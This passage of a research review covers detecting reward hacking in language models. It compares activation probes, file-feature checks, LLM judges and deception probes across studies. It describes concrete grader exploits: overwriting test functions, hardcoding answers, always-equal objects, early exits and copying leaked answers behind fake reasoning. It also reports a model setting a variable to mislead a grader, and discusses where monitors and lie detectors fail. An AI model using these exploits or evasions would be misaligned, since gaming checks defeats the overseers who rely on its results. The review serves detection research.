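It is harder to establish what the detector has learned. With editable tests, hacking turns tended to be short, and a rule that ranked shorter turns as more suspicious would have had an AUC of 0.78 without reading any activations. With read-only tests, 93% of the cheating solutions named the shortcut in a comment, so a detector could do well by responding to words such as "hardcoded". The researchers tested the second possibility on rollouts from later training runs whose code contained no such words. The detector with learned weights still had an AUC of 0.98, so comments can't fully explain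 its performance.

The 0.987 figure and Wu and Tang's 0.97 come from different models and different hacks, so the gap between them doesn't show that detectors learned from labels are better than those built from general sentences. A fair comparison would score the same rollouts with both kinds of detector.

### Hacking and declining to hack in long tasks

HackTrace rollouts are short, but real coding agents can work for hours. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied the larger Qwen3.5-27B on longer tasks. Their rollouts ran for up to 120 turns and about 80,000 tokens each, with long stretches of reasoning between calls to tools such as a text editor. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose designers altered the unit tests so that no honest solution can pass. The model hacked in 42 of 103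 rollouts.

The labels apply to segments of about one sentence rather than to whole rollouts, because most of an 80,000-token rollout is ordinary work even when it ends in a hack. Meek and colleagues had a language model, GLM-5, mark the segments that show hacking. They then had it mark segments in which the model that produced the rollout declines to hack, for instance by deciding to submit a correct program and accept that the tests will fail.

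These two kinds of segment are a good contrast because in both, the model has usually noticed that the tests are impossible and is deciding what to do about it. Comparing hacking with ordinary coding would not separate the choice to hack from the situation that prompted it.

To build the direction, the researchers average the activations within each segment. For each class $C$, either hacking ($h$) or declining ($d$), they take the mean over that class's segments in a rollout and subtract the mean over the rollout's other reasoning segments:

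$$v_C = \frac{1}{|R_C|}\sum_{r \in R_C}\big[\mu_r(S_C) - \mu_r(\neg S_C)\big]$$

$R_C$ is the set of training rollouts that contain at least one segment of the class, $\mu_r(S_C)$ is the mean over the class's segments in rollout $r$, and $\mu_r(\neg S_C)$ is the mean over the rest. Subtracting within a rollout removes much of what is specific to that problem, for the same reason that within-problem AUC compares rollouts of one problem. They then scale both vectors to length 1, written $\hat{v}$, and subtract:

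$$u = \frac{\hat{v}_h - \hat{v}_d}{\lVert \hat{v}_h - \hat{v}_d \rVert}$$

Suppose $\hat{v}_h = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $\hat{v}_d = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$. The second number is high in both, perhaps because it tracks closeness to a decision. Subtracting $\hat{v}_d$ from $\hat{v}_h$ removes this shared part and leaves (1.2, 0), which scales to the unit vector $u = (1, 0)$. The real vectors also overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35. The researchers computed such a direction at every fourth layer and kept the one from layer 35, which best separated hacking from declining in eight validation rollouts.

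This is the difference-in-means method again, applied to the model's own behaviour instead of written sentences. It needed only 24 labelled rollouts, all of which ended in a hack.

Meek and colleagues built the direction mainly for steering, but they also tried it as a monitor. They noticed that the scores of individual tokens jumped around just before a hack. To test whether these spikes were informative, they used either the mean or the highest score in a window of reasoning just before a tool call to predict whether the call would write a hack into the code. The highest score was consistently the better predictor, after adjusting for how far the rollout had got and how often the model had already submitted.

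This fits the HackTrace result, in which the eight highest scores worked better than the mean, although the two studies used different models and detector designs. It suggests that the signal of a hack is brief, so averaging over a long rollout will tend to dilute it. But the evidence from long tasks comes from about 40 hacked rollouts of one model. The spikes could also coincide with sentences where the model states its plan, which someone reading the reasoning would notice anyway.

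### When the labels mark the model

How well a detector trained on labels can work is limited by how closely the labels match the behaviour. The match is looser in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, where each text is labelled only by which fine-tuned version of a model wrote it, hacking or control. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao used Falcon, Llama and Qwen models with seven to eight billion parameters. The hacking versions were fine-tuned on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that game a scoring rule on harmless tasks.

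Their detector doesn't read activations directly. It first passes them through a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a list of features of which only a few are active at a time, and to reconstruct the original from that list. These features are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. A standard compression step (principal component analysis) shortens the list, and logistic regression turns it into a probability $p_{t,\ell}$ for each token $t$ and layer $\ell$. The final score is the average over tokens $T$ and over the last four layers $L$:

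$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} p_{t,\ell}$$

The researchers then tested the detector on models it had not been trained on, whose fine-tuning data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking examples. The detector's average score generally rose with the share of hacking examples, though less clearly in Qwen. They compared its verdicts on individual answers with GPT-4o's, using the F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of hacking answers that are flagged, and equals 1 only if both are perfect. For models trained on some hacking examples, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

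Jiang and colleagues object that these labels record which model wrote a text, not whether it contains a hack. Every answer from the hacking version is labelled a hack in training, including the honest ones. The classifier can therefore succeed by detecting any consistent difference between the two versions, such as tone or answer length. Both versions answered the same prompts, which rules out differences in topic, but fine-tuning on two different datasets changes much more than a model's willingness to cheat.

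The results from the mixed models don't answer the objection, because a detector that measured only how much School of Reward Hacks data a model had been trained on would also give rising scores. The F1 scores are better evidence, since they concern single answers, but interpreting them requires knowing how often each model hacked. If 80% of a model's answers were hacks, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.89.

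A detector like this may still be useful for checking whether someone has fine-tuned a model on bad data. Labels that describe each answer are better for finding the individual answers that game the grader. Averaging over all tokens may also lose information, because the scores changed as the models wrote out their reasoning. In Llama they started high and fell, and in Qwen they rose towards the end.

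### What the labels cost

A detector learned from labelled hacking needs examples of hacking to train on. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained one of their probes on outputs from three runs in which the model had already learned to overwrite the tests. In practice, this means letting a model learn to hack, then restarting training with a detector. Collecting examples takes more computing time when the tasks are long. Each of the 103 rollouts in the study by Meek and colleagues took about three hours on a high-end GPU, on tasks designed to make honest success impossible.

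A detector can work well with far fewer labelled examples than HackTrace contains. With 294 positive examples, the detector that reads activations during coding had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.98 with all 11,003. Public collections are also growing. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) includes 3,632 hacking rollouts and 2,352 legitimate ones from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Outsiders can't read those models' activations, but they can run the text through an open model and record its activations instead. None of this helps with a hack that nobody has noticed yet, which remains the best argument for using general sentences.

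The other difficulty is that the labels are not always accurate. GLM-5's labels for hacking segments had an F1 of 0.784 against human labels. If precision and recall were equal, about one in five flagged segments would be wrong and the judge would miss about one in five real ones. In some segments labelled as hacking, the model only considered a hack and then rejected it, so Meek and colleagues added a second round of judging for one of their other methods. In five of the 24 training rollouts, the judge found no hacking segment, although each rollout had ended in a hack. The direction therefore comes from hacks that appear in the model's reasoning, and it may work less well on hacks that the model never mentions.

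Judging finished code is easier. In HackTrace, a second language model agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of the rollouts it checked, and a person who reviewed 305 rollouts agreed with the final labels on 97.0%. Five of the reviewer's nine disagreements were over edits to the test file that the reviewer didn't count as shortcuts.

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers reviewed machine-generated examples of reward hacking and accepted about 81%. They disagreed with the labels more often for subjective hacks, such as making a program needlessly complex to satisfy a grader. Automatic judges seem to do worse on agents. The four strongest language models that Quan and colleagues could test on all six sources were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on rollouts with many turns and tool use. The sources of those rollouts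 differ from the others in several ways, so length and tool use may not be the cause.

Random label errors tend to weaken a detector somewhat, but consistent errors are worse because the detector learns them. HackTrace's first round of labelling counted some failed hacks as honest, including a whole family in which the model emptied the test file and wrote no solution. When Jiang and colleagues later scored these rollouts with detectors trained on the early labels, two detectors ranked them below honest failures, with AUCs of 0.16 and 0.20, while MultiMax still had an AUC of 0.80.

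## The case that checking the output is enough

HackTrace's labels came mostly from a judge that read finished files. If reading the files is enough to find hacks, a developer may not need activations. Sceptics make this argument about tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics. They say a hack may fool the grader but still shows in the output, where a simpler test can find it.

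### A probe against a string match

A small experiment from July 2026 supports the sceptics. A researcher with a free cloud GPU used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to work out expressions such as 25 − 12 + 8 from left to right. The researcher planted a bug in the grader so that it also accepted the result of reading every minus sign as a plus. For this expression, it would accept 45 as well as the correct answer, 21.

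At first the bug made no difference, because the model never produced the wrong number that the grader accepted, and GRPO can only reinforce what a model already does some of the time. The researcher then printed that number in the prompt as the answer from a previous attempt, added a worked example that copied it, and lengthened the expressions to eight terms so that calculating the answer often failed. Within about five training steps, the hack rate rose from 0% to 100% and accuracy fell from 64% to 0%, because the model had stopped calculating and printed the number from the prompt instead.

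The researcher then trained probes on labelled rollouts from this model, with separate prompts for training and testing. The table compares the probes with detectors that don't read activations.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer matches the number in the prompt | 100% correct |
| Probe on the average activation over the model's answer | AUC 0.998 |
| Size of the answer | AUC 0.98 |
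| Probability the model gave to its own output | AUC 0.91 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | AUC 0.565 |

A probe trained on shuffled labels had an AUC of only 0.54, so the main probe had picked up a real signal. But the main probe was no better than a string match. The size of the answer alone was almost as good, because ignoring the minus signs makes the answer larger.

A probe that could warn of hacking before the model answered would have an advantage over checking the output, but the probe on the last prompt token did little better than guessing. The researcher concludes that the model settles on copying only as it writes. The activation at the last prompt token is also the same for every rollout of a given prompt, so a probe there could at best identify prompts that tend to lead to hacking. It could not separate a prompt's hacked rollouts from its honest ones. A probe on the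 first few tokens of the answer reached 0.996, but the whole answer was only a few tokens long.

Unlike the string match, recomputing the sum doesn't require knowing what the hack is, and it would also catch every wrong answer. That makes the sceptical case very strong for arithmetic, but it also makes the example a little artificial, because anyone who can compute the right answer so easily can put that computation in the grader, leaving no hack to detect. The researcher therefore suggests looking next at tasks without a checkable answer, where reading activations may be the only option.

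### Whether disguised hacks emerge

A probe would be more useful if the model hid the copied number behind plausible steps. The researcher tried to produce this hack by changing the grader to require at least four lines of steps with each answer, which it didn't check. The model could then earn reward by writing arbitrary steps and ending with the number from the prompt.

The model never learned to write fake derivations. The hack rate reached 6% once and otherwise stayed at zero, while accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The researcher's explanation is that the model never happened to write a fake derivation, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. If this holds generally, training will tend to produce obvious hacks, because a model is more likely to stumble on them.

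Some rough numbers show how strong this filter could be. Wu and Tang's training runs sampled 256 rollouts at each of 200 steps, or 51,200 in all. If a disguised hack had a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in any one rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once would be

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{51{,}200} \approx 0.40$$

If the chance is one in a million, this falls to about 5%. The filter should weaken as training runs grow, because they sample many more rollouts, and as models become more capable, because they may find elaborate hacks more often.

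The disguised hack also competed with more successful honest answers than the obvious one did, since honest arithmetic succeeded 78% of the time at the start of this second run. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, a successful hack gets an advantage of about 0.53 when 78% of the rollouts in its group succeed, compared with 3.87 when it is the only success in a group of 16. Harder sums might have given a different result. The researcher calls the experiment a strong hint, not a proof, because it used one very small model, one toy task and a single run of each kind.

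Wang, Joshi and colleagues found in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) that disguised hacks did emerge in somewhat larger models. They trained models from the same Qwen2.5 family on harder mathematics problems, with the correct answer disguised in the prompt as a problem ID. A three-billion-parameter model learned to use the ID. In one example, the reasoning works towards a wrong number, appears to correct itself and ends on the leaked answer.

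Recomputing the answer can't expose this hack, because the leaked answer is correct. Wang and colleagues identified it by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed. Monitors that read the model's reasoning were also unreliable. In one test, a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off at an F1 of about 0.7. On programming problems with a leaked solution, a smaller monitor's F1 stayed below 0.1.

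The paper's own detector cuts the written reasoning short at several points, makes the model answer immediately and records how often the answer earns the reward, all without reading activations. A model that relies on the leak can answer correctly almost from the start, while one that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning. This method reached F1 scores of nearly 1.0 and about 0.6 on the same two tests. So a simple check of the output misses the hack, but a developer can still detect it by testing the model's behaviour under altered conditions, which requires generating many extra answers.

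A correct answer can also come from luck. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes tasks with only a few possible answers, where a model can earn reward by guessing and still write a plausible justification. The output then looks the same as if the model had solved the task honestly.

### File features against activations

In programming tasks, running more tests is the closest equivalent of recomputing a sum. It shows whether a program is wrong, but not whether the model cheated. Among HackTrace rollouts with read-only tests, about 16,400 hacks passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. The judge classed another 8,354 solutions that passed the visible tests as honest but wrong. Treating every program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones as a hack would therefore mislabel an honest mistake about one time in three.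 This may not matter for training, since neither kind of program deserves a reward, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model cheats.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a better output check. It computes 22 features of the finished files and combines them with logistic regression. Fifteen describe changes to the test file, such as how many test cases the model removed or altered. The other seven describe the solution, such as how many of the visible tests' expected outputs appear in it word for word and whether it reads any input. The table compares this check with MultiMax, the activation-based detector described earlier, and with a combined detector that adds the scores of three activation-based detectors to this check's score.

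| Detector | AUC, all | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests | Hacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Time per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 file features | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 75% | 1.2 ms |
| Activations (MultiMax) | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 92% | 3.2 ms |
| Combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 99% | 8.4 ms |

The file features and the activations have nearly the same AUC. The difference of 0.002 is well within the margin of error, and the file features do better when the model can edit the tests. But activations have a clear advantage at a single strict threshold. The combined detector orders only 0.3% of pairs wrongly, compared with 1.5% for the file features alone. Adding activations therefore helps, though much less than their AUC of 0.987 might suggest.

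This result did not hold for a second model. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the study on Llama-3.1-8B with editable tests, the file features had an AUC of 0.995, MultiMax had 0.920 and the combined detector had 0.987, so adding activations made detection worse. Almost all of Llama's shortcuts were edits to the test file, and checking only whether that file had changed gave an AUC of 0.942.

The comparison favours checking the output in two ways. The judge that labelled the data saw the same analysis of test-file changes that supplied 15 of the features. The labels also cover only shortcuts visible in the final files. A hack that left no trace there would be labelled honest, and flagging it would lower a detector's score, so a dataset labelled this way cannot show that activations reveal hacks the output conceals.

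Someone has to design the file features, which limits their use. A more general alternative is to ask a language model whether the submission takes a shortcut. Asked this, Qwen3-8B recognised hard-coded answers very well (AUC 0.995) but did poorly on edited tests (0.672). The good file-based detector also needs labelled data, since it was trained on the same labelled rollouts as the probes.

The hacks in Wu and Tang's experiments are at least as easy to find, since searching the submission for a definition of `run_tests()` would catch them all. Wu and Tang write that these rollouts are unambiguously distinguishable from honest solving, and that restricting the model's permissions would generally be simpler than intervening on its representations. They use the set-up as a controlled test, which is reasonable because studying how hacking develops requires reliable labels. The shortcut direction's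 AUC of 0.97 is evidence about what the direction tracks, but it doesn't show that anyone needs the direction to find these hacks.

### Judges that read the whole run

For agents that work on larger tasks, the usual output check is a language model that reads a record of the run. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a language-model judge and a detector for edited test files as ways of finding reward hacking on programming problems where agents could hard-code answers or edit the test files. It checked the results against human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little.

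Newer benchmarks measure hacking in much the same way. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and gives two language-model judges the final code, the agent's written results, a log of the files it read and wrote, its calls to the evaluator, and scores recomputed on held-out data. This evidence includes much more than the final answer, but none of it comes from activations. Measured this way, the average hacking rates of seven agents ranged from about 21% to 76%.

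Judges do much worse when the hacks are subtler. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, the best model, GPT-5.2, detected only 45% of hacks when it saw one rollout at a time. Judges did better when they compared several rollouts side by side. The hacks included style manipulation and other exploits that depend on meaning more than on a visible change to the tests. Some of the misses may come from the disputed labels mentioned earlier, but the result still counts against the claim that reading the output is always enough. It is consistent with the narrower claim that reading works for hacks that are obvious to a reader.

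### Reading activations before the turn ends

A detector that reads activations can run before the files are finished. To test how early it can work, Jiang and colleagues replayed stored rollouts and computed MultiMax scores partway through the final turn. The AUC was 0.794 after a tenth of the turn, 0.917 at the halfway point, 0.949 after three quarters and 0.982 after nine tenths. For comparison, a probe that interrupts the model to ask whether it has responded truthfully reached 0.902 at the three-quarter mark.

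This head start is smaller than it looks because the model had often written a lot by then. The final turn follows any earlier attempts, so a tenth of the way into it, about half of the rollout was complete on average. The researchers also measured progress by the length of the finished turn, not by when the shortcut began, so by the three-quarter mark the shortcut may already be in the code, where a text-based check could also find it. They didn't run the file features on unfinished code, so the experiment doesn't show that activations give an earlier warning than the text does.

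Early detection also has little practical benefit in this setting. A turn contains at most 600 tokens, and each takes about 25 milliseconds, so stopping three quarters of the way through saves less than four seconds. To keep harmful code from running, a developer can check the files after the model writes them and before anything executes them. Early detection should matter more in long tasks, where an agent may reason for thousands of tokens before it acts.

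Saving compute is a better argument for using activations when the alternative is a language model. The combined detector takes about 8 milliseconds, while asking Qwen3-8B about the finished files takes about 36 milliseconds and over a thousand extra tokens. A large commercial judge would use even more compute. The file features use less than the combined detector or a language model, but they work only where a few simple features can describe the likely hacks.

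### Signs before sustained hacking

Another reply to the sceptics is that output checks find hacking only after it has started, while a model may learn what it needs for hacking much earlier. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, call this earlier learning PRIME, after the initials of the title. They divide it into three components:

- correctness self-assessment, which is judging whether a solution does what the task asks
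- proxy recognition, which is predicting whether the grader will accept it
- exploit reasoning, which is identifying how a solution could pass the grader and still fail the task

The experiments used GRPO to train several models, mainly Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on programming problems. The grader used an incomplete set of tests and had three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before the tests failed, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. A separate, complete set of tests measured real success. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 with the grader but less than 0.1 on the complete tests.

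Beigi and colleagues measured the components in three ways. They had two language models score the reasoning the model wrote during training. They also showed the model a problem and a submitted solution, and asked whether the solution was correct, whether a limited grader would accept it, and whether some mechanism could let it pass without solving the task. The same two language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. Finally, they used activations recorded just before the model answered these questions.

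When the model was questioned, correctness self-assessment crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, proxy recognition at step 47 and exploit reasoning at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

Correctness self-assessment, the earliest of these signs, is less informative than its name suggests, because the scoring rule gives high marks for a clear verdict on a solution, whether or not the verdict is right. At step 40, after this sign had crossed its threshold, the model's reasoning still presented 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200 this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the reasoning acknowledged that the output was wrong. Exploit reasoning is more informative, because a high score requires a specific account of how the hack works.

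About 32.7% of the exploit recognition found by questioning was absent from the written reasoning. Some of this gap may come from the questions, since asking whether a solution could pass without solving the task suggests a possibility the model might not have considered. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat clean reasoning as proof that a model doesn't know about a loophole. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* found that probes in open models can stay informative when the written reasoning no longer shows the hack.

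### Forecasting hacking by asking questions

To turn the answers into a forecast, Beigi and colleagues used a fixed set $D$ of known hacks and computed the share for which the model scored at least 4 on all three components at step $t$:

$$\Phi_t = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\mathbf{1}[C_{i,t} \ge 4]\;\mathbf{1}[P_{i,t} \ge 4]\;\mathbf{1}[E_{i,t} \ge 4]$$

$C$, $P$ and $E$ are the scores for correctness self-assessment, proxy recognition and exploit reasoning. If the set contains 100 hacks and the model scores at least 4 on all three components for 35 of them, $\Phi_t$ is 0.35. $\Phi_t$ crossed 0.35 at about step 124, some 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The length of this lead depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose to describe the curve, but they report that the crossing also came before sustained hacking for nearby thresholds.

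Two quantities that both rise during training will appear to predict each other, so the researchers ran a stricter test. They took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and grouped them by current hack rate and by $\Phi$. The table shows each group's hack rate 20 steps later.

| $\Phi$ now | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now 5–15% | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
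| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

In every column, a higher $\Phi$ goes with more hacking later. Checkpoints that hardly hacked but had a high $\Phi$ went on to hack more than checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low $\Phi$. This is good evidence that questioning provides information that the current hack rate doesn't. But checkpoints from the same run resemble their neighbours, so 200 of them amount to far fewer independent tests.

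A sceptic can accept all this and still see no need to examine activations, because the 40-step lead comes from questioning the model and reading its answers. The method also requires known hacks, which the researchers identified with the complete tests, and anyone who has those tests can run them during training. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the grader's pass rate rose to 86%. That widening gap might have revealed the hacking at about the same time as the questions did.

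### Activation vectors from a late checkpoint

Activations in the same study seem to give an even earlier signal. For each component, Beigi and colleagues computed a concept direction as the difference in mean activations between high-scoring answers (4 or 5) and low-scoring ones (0 or 1). On held-out examples, these directions identified high-scoring answers with AUCs of 0.86 for correctness self-assessment, 0.90 for proxy recognition and 0.85 for exploit reasoning. The directions also gave high values when questioning revealed a component that the written reasoning had not expressed. By this measure, the components emerged at about steps 22, 43 and 96, a few steps before they appeared in the model's answers.

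But the researchers computed the directions from the model's answers at step 200, when high and low scores were both plentiful, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. Step 200 was about 36 steps after sustained hacking began, and nobody could have had these directions at step 96. The result shows that an early trace existed, but not that a developer could have detected it at the time. To get a warning during training, a developer would have to take directions from one finished run and hope that they also worked in the next.

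These activations also come from the questioning sessions, not from the model's own attempts at the problems. The directions therefore track how the model assesses a solution it is shown, which is a different task from catching a hack as the model writes one. Removing the directions did reduce hacking, so they seem to be connected to it in some way.

The best evidence against relying on output alone comes from an experiment that changed the grader during training. At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, the researchers switched one copy of the model to the complete tests. Hacking fell to 3%, but $\Phi$ stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the faulty grader, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. An output check just before the faulty grader was restored would have found little hacking, even though the model's answers to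 the questions showed that it still understood the loopholes.

A careful programmer who never cheats would also score well on these questions, though, because they require understanding a loophole, not using it. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest $\Phi$ of the models compared, at 0.82, but hacked less often than the other instruction-tuned models.

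## Whether deception and evaluation awareness are useful signals

A good detector has to respond to the hack itself, not just to knowledge of a loophole. In Wu and Tang's experiments, neither deception nor evaluation awareness tracked hacking well. Both seem like plausible signals, because a hacked submission passes off broken work as finished and a model presumably has to know about a grader to exploit it. Wu and Tang chose the two concepts for similar reasons.

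Later research points to a different explanation for each concept. Deception probes depend heavily on the examples used to build them, so a different set of sentences might have worked better. The problem with evaluation awareness is more basic, because a model may be just as aware of a test when it solves the task honestly as when it reward hacks.

### Exploiting, misleading and noticing a test

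A model can exploit a grader without deception or evaluation awareness. The small arithmetic model described earlier learned to copy a number from the prompt because copying earned reward. It could learn this without representing a grader or anyone's beliefs.

Misleading someone doesn't require a grader either. In one scenario researchers often use to test lie detectors, an AI trading agent acts on an insider tip and then tells its manager that it had no inside information. The lie protects the agent from blame, but it doesn't exploit a scoring rule.

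In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated company, where it learned that an engineer planned to retire it and was having an affair. The model didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a tool that translates activations into text produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which suggests that the model had noticed the test. Researchers trust such phrases more when the same theme recurs across tokens.

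Reward hacking, deception and evaluation awareness can also occur together. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited them, and set a variable called `No_macro_used` to True. The tool's text described this variable as a trick to mislead a grader. A deception probe is more likely to detect a hack like this than a hack that openly replaces a test function.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. A model that overwrites a Python test function is deceptive in this sense only if it means to mislead the people who rely on the result, because the function itself has no beliefs.

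It is hard to tell whether a model means to deceive. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. The dog may want to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining leads to playing in the garden. Reinforcement learning creates the same ambiguity. In one experiment they discuss, a model summarised loan applications and earned reward for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. This got past the monitor, but it could have been a habit that training reinforced rather than a plan. A low deception score during a hack may therefore be correct.

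### How a deception probe is built

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published a widely used deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They put simple true statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, into the model's response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. Because the response was identical, any difference in its activations had to come from the instruction.

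The probe is a logistic regression trained to predict which instruction the model had received. Its training data were the activations at every token of the response except the last five. Leaving those out makes it harder for the probe to rely on whether the completed statement is true. A new response's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe had AUCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), even though it was trained on simple facts.

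The recipe did much worse when Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Google's Gemma 2 9B, with an average AUC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The AUC was 0.984 when the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know, the AUC was 0.374, which means the detector usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

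Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out which design choices mattered. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The choice of layer explained 2.7%, and the choice of training facts 2.5%. The average AUC reached 0.797 when they picked the best wording for each dataset with hindsight, and 0.721 with the best single wording they could choose in advance.

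This is a good reason not to generalise from Wu and Tang's weak result, since they tried only one set of deception sentences. Two of the three pairs they print are about hiding intentions or a secret agenda, which has little to do with a visible change to a test function. But the third describes creating an illusion of correctness so that an evaluator misses the flaws, which is close to reward hacking. Poor wording is therefore a plausible but not certain explanation for the weak result.

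### What lie detectors respond to

A probe can separate lies from honest answers for the wrong reason. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier kinds of probe for this problem. They had three models answer factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther. To stop the probes from relying on the system prompt, they also placed both answers after the character's prompt.

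In another test, the correct answer broke an instruction and the false answer followed it. The instruction might be to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, with "(13)" and "[11]" as the answers offered. The table gives the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where AUC is the chance that a probe rates a correct answer as more honest than a false one.

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Correct answer breaks the instruction |
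|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe in the first row is by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second comes from *Did you lie?* (2026), and the third is the method that had an AUC of 0.993 on Anthropic's sleeper agents. The results in the last column suggest that these probes respond more to disobedience than to falsehood.

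A probe that detects disobedience instead of deception would have a serious weakness as a detector for reward hacking. It could flag hacks in ImpossibleBench, where the model was told not to modify the tests, and miss them in HackTrace, where the prompts allowed shortcuts, so a hack followed the instructions.

The new probe's training data included prompts with instructions to give a wrong answer, so its perfect score in the last column is expected. Its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence. There are probably other confounds. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the instruction test and two similar ones, but its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

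It is also debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Smith and colleagues point out that an actor says false things without trying to fool the audience. *Did you lie?* raises a related worry that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs that would make their statements lies.

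Other tests also found that detectors transfer poorly between kinds of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but did badly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Training on every kind of example largely solved the problem. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors on an earlier benchmark often failed on new types of lie, especially when the transcript didn't reveal the lie, which is when reading activations would be most valuable.

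Even a high AUC may not be enough for monitoring agents. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect falsification on recorded runs of Gemini agents. The probe's AUC was 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the runs with falsification. At the same threshold, an honest run of 20 turns would have about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the turns were independent. The activations also came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the recorded text, so the probe measured that model's representation of the transcripts rather than the internal state of the Gemini agents.

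### Asking whether the answer was truthful

Another approach is a self-report probe, which adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and a fixed answer, "Yes", to the finished transcript, then reads the activation at the last token. The model doesn't choose the answer, so the probe doesn't depend on an honest confession. The idea is that "Yes" produces a different activation after a hack than after honest work.

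Jiang and colleagues tested two versions of the probe on HackTrace, both trained on labels for attempted shortcuts. The version that showed the model only the finished files had an AUC of 0.993, and the version that kept the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.990. Both scores are slightly above MultiMax's, but the extra question makes the probe about ten times slower. A probe built around honesty can therefore detect hacking very well, so Wu and Tang's weak result may come from how they extracted the direction rather than from the concept.

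Another result makes this explanation less convincing. Jiang and colleagues also had the model reread the finished files without any question about honesty, and a detector trained on those activations had an AUC of 0.998. That detector used more layers and token averages, so the comparison isn't exact, but the honesty question clearly wasn't necessary for a high AUC.

The second result, described earlier, is that a probe trained on successful exploits, with the same question and fixed answer, ranked most attempted shortcuts below honest work. This suggests that what the probe measures depends heavily on its labels, and that the wording of the question doesn't guarantee that it measures honesty. A cleaner test would be to train a self-report probe on ordinary lies and apply it to hacks without retraining.

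### Steering towards hacking makes characters lie

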